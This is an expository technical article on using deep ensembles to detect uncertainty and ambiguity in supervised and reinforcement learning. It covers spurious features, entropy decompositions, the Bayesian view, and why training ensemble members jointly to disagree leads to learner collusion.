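# Ensembles for detecting uncertainty and ambiguity, from supervised learning to reinforcement learning

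## What can an ensemble be uncertain about?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called *members*, trained on the same task. Engineers often build ensembles because the average of several imperfect predictions tends to be more accurate than a typical single prediction. Ensembles can also help detect uncertainty. When members give different answers to the same input, the spread of those answers, called *disagreement*, may indicate that the training data did not determine the answer. A hospital could send such cases to a doctor, and a robot could slow down. Whether disagreement is a reliable signal depends on why the answer is uncertain.

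The simplest setting is supervised learning. A developer gathers examples, each with an input $x_i$ (a photograph, say) and a label $y_i$ ("cow"), and chooses a family of candidate rules, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a wrong answer is. Training searches the family for a rule $h$ with a low average loss on the $N$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

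The developer hopes that the same rule will do well on photographs nobody has labeled. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, state the usual assumption behind that hope, which is that old and new examples are all independent draws from one fixed distribution. In practice, the labeled examples (the *source data*) and the inputs people later give the model (the *target data*) often come from different places.

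A *deep ensemble* is a set of models with the same architecture, trained on the same data with different random seeds (Jain and Bates, 2025, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*). The seed controls things such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of its members' predictions.

Training several networks instead of one is useful partly because a single network's probabilities can be badly off. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that mislabels two test pictures as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83% and 88%. The deeper reason is that a single probability can be the same whether one knows a lot or very little, as their coin example shows. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads is 1/2. If the coin could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely, the chance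 of heads averaged over the possible biases is also 1/2. The two cases differ in the spread of possible biases, which is zero for the fair coin and covers the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. An ensemble gives a crude estimate of this kind of spread, with each member standing for one candidate rule.

Ideally, a learner would keep every rule that fits the data. If the labels contain no errors and the true rule is in the family, it can discard each rule that gets any training example wrong and apply the rest to new inputs. When the remaining rules all agree, the answer follows from the data and the choice of family. Changing the family can change the result, even with the same data. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's illustrations, the rules are rectangles drawn around the positive examples. All the fitting rectangles agree on two of three new points if their sides must be parallel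 to the axes, but on none if they can be tilted. A deep ensemble contains only a few of the enormous number of rules that fit well, all picked by the same training procedure, so its agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the whole set.

### Cows, camels and three kinds of doubt

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the field's standard thought experiment about this. A developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most cows are on green pasture and most camels are in the desert. The trained network fails on cows on a beach because it has learned to classify landscapes, labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the source data but not in general. In a stricter version of the example, every cow stands on grass and every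 camel on sand, and the network then receives three new pictures.

One picture is a blur, shot at dusk with a moving camera. Among pictures that look like this, some are cows and some are camels. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*. It comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Good ensemble members would all predict something like 60% cow, so each prediction is uncertain but the predictions hardly differ.

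Another picture shows a giraffe. Nothing in the source data constrains how a network classifies it. The ensemble members may disagree, or they may all output "camel" because of the long neck. This picture produces *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The right data would remove it, in this case labeled giraffes and a "giraffe" label added to the set of classes. This kind of epistemic uncertainty is novelty.

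The last picture is sharp and well lit, and shows an ordinary cow on sand. Both the animal and the background are familiar, but two rules, "go by the animal" and "go by the background", fit the source data perfectly and give opposite answers here. This is *ambiguity*, where two or more rules fit the training data equally well but differ on new inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use this strict version of the example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, and note that one labelled image of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between the rules.

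Ambiguity is epistemic, since knowledge would remove it, but it does not fit the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data will remove. A million more cows on grass would fit both rules as well as the first thousand did. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Inputs come in two kinds, 0 and 1. A hidden bit, set by a fair coin, fixes the label of every input of kind 1. All the training data are of kind 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit. No amount of this data gives any information about the label at 1, but a single observation at 1 would settle it. The uncertainty about that label is not aleatoric either, because someone who knew the hidden bit would know the label.

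Young also considers the case where labels are slightly noisy and a small share $\eta$ of the data does come from kind 1. The number of samples needed then grows as $1/\eta$. If one cow picture in ten thousand shows sand, the developer needs about ten thousand pictures before the collection starts to help. So even an inexact tie between the rules can matter in practice.

This also happens outside thought experiments. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. They then measured the effect using pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at twenty sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from some of the sites misclassified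 19% of animal pictures taken at those sites on other days and 41% of those taken at new sites, although the mix of species was broadly the same.

It would be too quick to blame the whole gap on a background rule. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, to 8% and 20%, but the new sites were still more than twice as bad. Lighting and camera angle change along with the scenery. (The wildlife cameras supply the other two pictures as well. Motion blur is a common nuisance at night, and Beery and colleagues left species absent from training for later work.)

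### When the members would and would not differ

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers encouraging evidence for ensembles. It compares networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed and that scored equally well on held-out source data. The networks behaved differently on stress tests, which probe behavior that ordinary test sets miss, in applications from medical imaging to language processing. Networks trained with different seeds can therefore learn different rules, which a deep ensemble needs if its disagreement is to expose ambiguity.

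They need not, though. Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary training favors simple rules built on the most salient feature, and that every member of a plain ensemble has this same bias. If color is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, five networks with five seeds may all become background classifiers. All five then output "camel" for the cow on sand, and the disagreement is zero. (Some methods train members to differ on unlabeled target pictures for exactly this reason.)

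Another failure looks similar, but more variety among equally good members would not fix it. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A network trained on such photographs does best on the source data by using the ink, because the doctor may have known things that the image does not show. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecification because the possible rules do not perform equally well. The spurious rule does better on the source data, so well-trained members should converge on it. The rules also perform differently in a milder version of the cow example, where the source data contain enough cows on sand to favor the animal rule. If a network still relies on the background in that case, it has failed to learn something that was in the data.

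### Where the definitions wobble

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what one holds fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss as its standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but notes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, adding a thermal sensor beside the camera might cleanly separate the two species in the blurred animal example, removing doubt that no number of further photographs could remove. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, also treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only until someone measures additional features.

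Researchers also disagree about how much uncertainty a case like the cow on sand contains. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner with exactly two candidate rules left, one giving a label probability 0 and the other probability 1. If epistemic uncertainty is the number of rules still possible, it is close to its minimum. If it is how much those rules disagree, it is at its maximum. A third view defines it by distance from the training data, which gives no fixed answer here. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people use these two terms for more quantities than two terms can distinguish. They are probably right, but the terms are too entrenched to avoid. For ensembles, the view based on disagreement is the natural one, since disagreement is what an ensemble can measure.

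The term "ambiguity" is even more confusing. Many papers use it for inputs whose label is inherently unclear, like the blur, so it means the same as aleatoric uncertainty. In Krogh and Vedelsby's work on ensembles from the 1990s, it means the spread of the members around their average, which is roughly what "disagreement" means here. Decision theorists use it for bets with unknown probabilities, such as a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of colors. Even the safer-looking synonym "underspecification" has another meaning, because Kirchhof and colleagues use it for cases where chatbot users leave out part of what they want. From here on, "ambiguity" means only the cow-on-sand case.

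### From labels to rewards

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts and receives a number that measures how well it is doing, but it isn't given the right answer for each input. For example, the agent might be a drone that photographs cattle. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, including its position, its battery level and what its camera shows. An *action* is a choice such as turning left or landing. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, such as 1 for every cow photographed.

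The drone should maximize reward over the whole flight, usually with sooner rewards counting for more. How much more depends on a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, photographing a cow ten steps from now counts $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, times as much as photographing one now. The *value function* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Given a good value function, the policy can simply choose the action with the highest value.

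Learning $Q$ is the hard part, because the true total is unknown until the flight is over. A common method trains the network after every step towards a *target value* (no relation to target data), made from the reward $r$ just received and the network's own estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the drone earns 1 and the network rates the best next action at 5, the target value is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. The 5 is the network's own unchecked estimate. If the correct value is 3, the network trains towards a target that is 1.8 too high.

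For many goals, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Developers instead ask people to judge examples of behavior, often by picking the better of two, and train a network called the *reward model* to predict the judgments. Its score serves as the reward. The reward model is a supervised model like the animal classifier, so ambiguity can arise in the same way. If the answers people preferred were always both more accurate and longer, then a reward for accuracy and a reward for length would both fit the judgments.

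The word "bootstrap" can confuse because it has two unrelated meanings. In statistics, the bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample. As Jain and Bates describe it, the analyst gives the original examples random weights, refits the model, and repeats this many times. In the classic version, the weights amount to drawing $n$ examples with replacement from the original $n$, which leaves out about 37% of them each time. Jain and Bates prefer smoother weights, so that every network still trains on every example. In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" means training an estimate towards a target that contains other estimates, as with the unchecked 5. Some ensembles of value functions do both. Plainer names for the two are *resampling* and *learning towards its own estimates*.

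Resampling cannot resolve the ambiguity about the cow on sand, because every resample from a collection of cows on grass also contains only cows on grass, and both rules fit it perfectly.

Using disagreement among several value functions as a warning is more complicated than doing the same with classifiers, because a value function's errors affect which inputs come next. If a classifier labels a cow a camel, it makes one error, and the next photograph is unaffected. The drone's outputs determine what its camera sees next, so its inputs are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution. If the value function rates flying over sand too low, the policy avoids sand, and the drone never makes the flight that would have corrected the estimate. If it rates sand too high, the drone flies there, because the policy picks the highest estimate and therefore favors overestimates. A drone that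 keeps learning as it flies would then collect evidence against its estimate. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the policy is trained on a fixed record of past flights, so training ends without that evidence.

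## How well does a deep ensemble measure uncertainty?

In supervised learning, an ensemble's outputs do not affect which inputs it sees next, so researchers can check its uncertainty estimates against a fixed set of labeled examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that later work follows and reports the early tests.

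### The recipe

The developer first chooses a loss that is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose that 60% of pictures like the blurred one show cows, and a network gives "cow" the probability $p$. With a squared-error loss, known as the Brier score, the expected loss is $0.6(1-p)^2 + 0.4p^2$, which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. With an absolute-error loss, it is $0.6(1-p) + 0.4p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so training would push the network towards false certainty. The log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is also proper. Most classifiers already use it, so this step usually requires no change.

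The developer then gives each network its own random starting weights and trains it on the whole dataset, in its own random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried resampling, but it made the results worse, which they attribute to each network seeing fewer distinct examples. They also describe an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs, each altered slightly to raise the loss. It helped on some datasets and had less effect as the ensemble grew.

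The default number of members is five. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

Here $M$ is the number of members and $p_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that member $m$ assigns to label $y$ for input $x$. The members never interact during training, so they can train in parallel, but five networks still need five times the computation and storage of one.

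On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a single network's top guess was wrong for 22.2% of images. An ensemble of five networks was wrong for 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten for 18.7%. The log loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten, so most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles on unfamiliar inputs by training networks on handwritten digits, then giving them letters. The averaged prediction on the letters became more uncertain as they added members. Monte Carlo dropout, the main alternative, runs one network several times with random units switched off. It remained confident about some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. This is a small example of a shared error, where members agree because they all make the same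 mistake.

### Results under distribution shift

In a larger comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how reliable uncertainty estimates remain as the inputs move away from the training data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to test photographs from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet. One of their measures was *calibration*. A well-calibrated classifier is right, for example, 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

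On the distorted ImageNet images, the median calibration error was 0.102 for a single network and 0.032 for an ensemble of ten. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence using held-out source data, had a median error of 0.072. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median error than the ensemble (0.034 against 0.037), but the ensemble did better on the harder distortions. Its error at the 75th percentile was 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for a single network. Ovadia and colleagues found that an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty.

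The ensemble was still unreliable despite its lead, and every method got worse as the shift grew. On a genetics task that mixed familiar bacteria with unfamiliar ones, even the best method was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence. On shifted images of digits, a Bayesian method did best instead, and dropout overtook the ensemble on the most heavily altered advertising data.

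These are older results on networks that are small by current standards. They mostly concern the averaged prediction, which combines the uncertainty of each member with the disagreement between members. An average probability of 0.5 can come from members that all predict about 0.5, or from an even split between members that predict near 0 and members that predict near 1.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

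Entropy provides a standard way to separate the two sources. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

It is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a yes/no question at even odds. To measure how far a member's prediction $p_m$ is from the ensemble's average $\bar p$, one can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$$

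It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The next step is to average it over the members and split the logarithm into two terms. The term with $\log_2 p_m(y)$ gives minus the average entropy of the members. In the other term, $\log_2 \bar p(y)$ is the same for every member, so averaging $p_m(y)$ simply gives $\bar p(y)$, and the term becomes the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

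$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within members, which many researchers interpret as aleatoric. The last term measures disagreement between members, which they interpret as epistemic. It equals the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of member. If one member, picked at random, had the correct probabilities, learning which member it was would reduce the uncertainty about the label by this amount on average.

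The table applies the formula to an ensemble of two members answering "Is this a camel?"

| Probability from each member | Total (bits) | Within members (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top row could be a blurred picture that is equally likely to show either animal. The middle row is the cow on sand when one member has learned to classify by the animal and the other by the background. Both rows have the same total, but choosing between the members' rules would help only in the middle row.

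The bottom row also shows the cow on sand, but both members have learned to classify by the background. Both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero even though the data do not determine the answer. No other formula applied to these two outputs could detect the ambiguity, because the outputs are the same as for an ordinary camel.

When the networks predict numbers, such as prices, the same idea works with variances. Each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble's total variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$ across members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that using only the variance of the $\mu_m$, as many people did at the time, gave worse uncertainty estimates than also training the networks to predict $\sigma_m^2$.

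Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the algebra but dispute that its terms measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. One of their examples resembles the coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. People often treat that uniform spread as complete ignorance, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest there. But the formula gives only about 0.28 bits of mutual information and counts the other 0.72 bits as aleatoric. If the learner knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the mutual information rises to a full bit, even though only two possibilities remain.

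They also argue that the aleatoric part cannot be separated from the learner's ignorance. The 0.72 bits are an average over possible coins. The actual coin might have an entropy of 0 bits or 1 bit, and we can't tell which from the calculation. Likewise, how well the average entropy of an ensemble's members measures aleatoric uncertainty depends on how accurate the members' predictions are.

The objection about rankings matters less for detecting ambiguity. The coin with two heads or two tails is like the cow on sand: two rules remain and give opposite answers, and someone looking for such cases would want them to get the highest score. The second objection is harder to avoid, and it is a reason to distrust any claim that an ensemble has measured how much noise is in the data. Five or ten members are also a very small sample of the possible rules. Wimmer and colleagues note that this affects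 the epistemic part most, since small ensembles systematically miss the less likely possibilities.

### Why members differ, and why they may not differ enough

All the members have the same architecture and training data, so any differences between them come from the training process. Training starts at random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different starting weights lead to different ones.

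This does not guarantee different rules, because two sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different starts and saved copies during each run. Copies from the same run mostly classified pictures alike, while networks from separate runs differed much more. The pattern was similar for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. A measure of disagreement based on the same divergence was 0.384 between separate runs and 0.153 within one run. It was only 0.034 for random versions of a network made by a simple Gaussian approximation around one solution.

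Separate runs are therefore a better source of variety than variations on one solution. Fort and colleagues also separated the effects of the seed's two parts, the starting weights and the order of the examples, and found that the starting weights contributed more variety.

There is still less variety than there could be. Fort and colleagues derived how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. For two networks with accuracies $a$ and $b$ on a task with $C$ classes, the disagreement rate would be

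$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) + (1-a)(1-b)\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The formula's first two terms cover pictures that only one of the two networks gets right, and the last covers pictures that both get wrong in different ways. At 90% accuracy on ten classes, the formula predicts disagreement on about 19% of pictures. Real networks disagreed less often than this, even with separate starts, so they make the same errors more often than chance would explain. Some of those errors probably come from pictures that are hard for any classifier. Others may come from a shared shortcut, and the formula does not separate these two causes.

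D'Amour and colleagues provide more direct evidence about rules, using three kinds of stress test. The first compares performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. The second uses data that differ from the source data in a chosen way, such as pictures from a different camera. The third changes one feature of an individual input and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

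If every model had learned the same bad rule, they would all do about equally badly on such tests. The differences between seeds that D'Amour and colleagues found therefore suggest that the models learned different rules. A developer who trains only one model gets an arbitrary one of those rules and has no other models whose disagreement could reveal the problem.

Networks trained from different seeds can vary without covering all the rules that fit the data, because they all share a bias towards easily learned features. In the strict cow example, a network can soon get its loss close to zero by using color alone. After that, training does little to make it learn shape, whatever its initial weights. Different seeds may produce networks that respond to different shades of green and sand. These networks will disagree about some pictures, but they may all still classify the cow on sand as a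 camel.

### What the spread estimates

There is a long-running dispute about what quantity an ensemble's disagreement approximates. In the Bayesian view, a learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible setting of the weights $\theta$ a probability, and uses the data $\mathcal{D}$ to update it to a *posterior*. The ideal prediction averages over all settings in proportion to the posterior:

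$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that a deep ensemble approximates it with a few well-spread points, each from a different region of high posterior probability. This fits what Fort and colleagues found, because many Bayesian approximations that need less compute explore only the neighborhood of a single solution. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), describes later work that strengthened the connection, including a modified ensemble that approximates Bayesian inference by penalizing each member for moving away from its own random draw from the prior. The survey notes that ordinary deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods, since their training doesn't select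 members in proportion to their posterior probability.

This difference matters when the data are ambiguous. If two rules fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior. A Bayesian learner that began with 30% on the animal rule and 70% on the background rule would keep that ratio however many cows on grass it saw, so it would remain unsure about the cow on sand. A deep ensemble can miss the animal rule entirely, because it contains only the rules that training happened to reach.

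Jain and Bates instead base their account on repeated sampling. They ask how much the prediction would change if the developer had drawn a different dataset or used a different seed. They prove that, under certain assumptions, mutual information estimated by resampling approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. They also split the resampling estimate into a part due to changes in the data and a part due to changes in the seed. A deep ensemble trains every member on the full dataset, so it can measure only the part due to the seed.

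To compare the parts, they took two datasets of everyday photographs, one of skin lesions and one of news articles, made several randomly reweighted versions of each, and trained several networks with different seeds on each version. On average, the part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seed, so the seed accounted for roughly 65% to 83% of the estimate. Ordinary deep ensembles gave values 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the seed part and ranked the test inputs in much the same order.

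This helps explain why deep ensembles work without resampling, but it does not show that they detect ambiguity, because ambiguity breaks the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the model family contains the true rule and that the data can identify its parameters. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. When both hold, mutual information shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, but more examples of cows on grass would not reduce the uncertainty about the cow on sand.

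They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data would. This is reasonable for error that comes from an unlucky seed, since averaging over more members makes the prediction steadier. But for the cow on sand, one labeled picture of the right kind would help more than any number of new members.

Two of their four tasks used pretrained models, which developers now use far more often than networks trained from scratch. For the news articles, they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a language model with 14.5 million parameters, after adding a randomly initialized final layer. For the skin lesions, they trained small new networks on features from an existing image model. The seed still accounted for the larger share. But these models are tiny compared with current language models, and ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights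 also start with the same learned features. If those features emphasize backgrounds over animals, a new seed for the final layer may not change that. The measured shares may therefore not hold for large pretrained models.

### Could one larger network do the same job?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) challenge the idea that disagreement is what makes ensembles good at measuring uncertainty. Members disagree more on shifted data, but each member also becomes less confident there, and unconfident members tend to disagree more anyway. Testing whether the shift itself adds disagreement requires comparing familiar and shifted pictures on which the individual members are equally unsure.

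Abe and colleagues compared ensemble disagreement on familiar and shifted data, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. They measured disagreement as the variance of the predicted probabilities. After they controlled for the members' own uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on both kinds of data. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points, or not statistically significant. They also show that exact Bayesian inference produces higher variance on unfamiliar inputs under the same kind of control, and conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from a posterior.

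In their other main experiment, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common design for image classifiers, with one wider network. The two had practically the same Brier score, 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test pictures and 0.210 on a newer set collected in the same way. For each picture, they then measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and about 0.77 on the newer one. In a second comparison, with an ensemble of a different design, the correlations were about 0.6, still as high as one would expect between two ensembles or two single networks of matched performance.

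For the Brier score, the benefit of averaging (the members' average score minus the ensemble's score) equals the variance between members, which measures their disagreement. So if averaging and a larger network help on the same pictures, disagreement partly indicates where a small network would improve if it were larger. This is useful, but different from knowing where the data allow several answers.

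Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under moderate or strong shift. Their result is compatible with that of Abe and colleagues because the wider networks were also no more accurate under those shifts, whereas Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that already matched its performance. Abe and colleagues also grant that training such a network is not always straightforward, and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance. A larger network can sometimes replace an ensemble, but adding width does not guarantee that it will.

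For ambiguity, the important pattern is the middle row of the table, where the members confidently contradict each other. A single network cannot show this pattern because it gives only one set of probabilities for each picture. Abe and colleagues could have detected it, since they controlled for the members' own confidence, but they found almost no more of it on shifted data than on familiar data. Their shifted pictures were ordinary photographs from other collections or distorted versions of familiar ones, and none of the sets was built to separate two rules that had fit the training data equally well. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an ensemble would behave in such a case, but it suggests that different seeds alone seldom produce confident contradictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and Fort and colleagues both suggested deliberately making the members' predictions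 less correlated as a possible remedy.

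## Does training the members to differ improve the ensemble?

The idea of deliberately making members differ is older than the deep ensemble, and its appeal comes from a short algebraic derivation. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) gives the derivation for networks that predict a number, with squared error as the loss.

### The case for rewarding spread

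Let $f_m$ be the prediction of member $m$, $\bar f$ the average of all $M$ predictions, and $y$ the correct answer. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the answer:

$$f_m - y = (f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(f_m - \bar f)(\bar f - y)$. The cross term vanishes when one averages over the members, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

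$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - \bar f)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. Suppose two networks count the cattle in an aerial photograph that shows 10. One outputs 9 and the other 13, so their squared errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average output is 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 is the spread, because each output is 2 away from the average and 2 squared is 4.

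If the members' own errors stay the same, more spread among their predictions must lower the ensemble's error. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded, "We want the networks to disagree!", but their attempt to produce useful disagreement had mixed results. They trained five small networks on 200 examples of a simple function, withholding a different portion from each. Withholding 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples could raise or lower the error.

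The identity also means that disagreement sets a minimum for the members' error. The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' mean squared error is at least as large as their spread. If the two networks count 5 and 15, the spread is 25, so their mean squared error is at least 25 whatever the true number is. We can calculate this minimum without a label. If both networks count 9, the minimum is zero, and we learn nothing about their error.

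Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao published in 1999, puts a preference for spread into the training loss. It adds the penalty

$$\sum_m (f_m - \bar f)\sum_{k \neq m}(f_k - \bar f)$$

The penalty is small when some members are above the average and others are below it. Because the deviations sum to zero, the inner sum is $-(f_m - \bar f)$. The whole penalty is then minus the sum of the squared deviations, so penalizing correlation is the same as rewarding spread.

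This argument assumes that the members' own errors stay the same, but training the members to differ can increase those errors. If the two cattle counts move further apart, to 7 and 15, the spread rises from 4 to 16, but the mean error also rises, from 5 to 17. The ensemble still answers 11, so its error is unchanged.

### Learner collusion

Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that training can produce this kind of empty spread by itself. They studied a loss with an adjustable reward for spread:

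$$L_\beta = \text{mean member loss} - \beta \times \text{spread}$$

With $\beta = 0$, each member trains independently, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. With $\beta = 1$, the identity makes the right side equal to the loss of the averaged prediction, so the members train jointly, as if they were one model. The apparent advantage of joint training is that it optimizes the prediction the developer will use. For other common losses, Jeffares and colleagues define spread as the mean member loss minus the ensemble's loss, and show that it is still a kind of variance around the average.

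The cattle counts show what goes wrong. If the networks answer $11 - c$ and $11 + c$, their mean error is $1 + c^2$ and their spread is $c^2$, so

$$L_\beta = 1 + (1 - \beta)c^2$$

Any offset $c$ raises the loss under independent training but has no effect on it under joint training, so joint training does not stop the networks from drifting apart. Above $\beta = 1$, a larger offset always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this lack of a minimum affects any loss that can grow without limit, including the log loss.

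The members may all contain nearly the same prediction, with offsets that cancel in the average. This offsetting is called *learner collusion*, and the training loss causes it. Such an ensemble has little real variety to average over, and its disagreement is useless as a warning of uncertainty because it can be large even where the data determine the answer.

The algebra shows only that joint training does not penalize offsets that cancel, so Jeffares and colleagues tested whether such offsets appear. They trained ensembles on four tables of numerical data, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spread on the test data stayed low for most values of $\beta$, then rose sharply as $\beta$ approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. They then subtracted each member's constant offset, which leaves the averaged prediction unchanged. At $\beta = 1$ this typically removed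 about half of the spread. They also deleted some of the members at random after training. This did little harm at lower values of $\beta$, but near 1 the error rose sharply, as one would expect if the deleted members had been cancelling the offsets of those that remained.

Joint training also made the ensembles less accurate. Jeffares and colleagues compared joint and independent training on ImageNet for eight network designs, measuring the accuracy of the averaged prediction. Independent training was more accurate for all eight, by 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. On smaller image datasets, joint training left a larger gap between training loss and test loss.

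Intermediate values of $\beta$ were less harmful, and some small image classifiers had their lowest test loss at these values. Jeffares and colleagues tried without success to fix full joint training by leaving out random members at each training step, so that the others could not rely on them. This reduced the spread, but each member saw less data and became weaker, as also happens when deep ensembles use resampling.

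### Pushing confident classifiers apart

Collusion explains why the extreme setting fails, but a more moderate reward for spread can also hurt, for a different reason. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four terms that either encourage or discourage spread. Encouraging spread improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of larger networks, such as ResNet-18, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on 29%. Discouraging spread left 74% of the large-network ensembles about as good or better.

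On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks classified 71.5% of pictures correctly. Adding a term that rewards the members for differing, equivalent to the one Jeffares and colleagues used, lowered accuracy to 71.1% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 70.2% at $\beta = 0.9$, the strongest setting. Large classifiers can therefore lose a little accuracy even when training is not fully joint.

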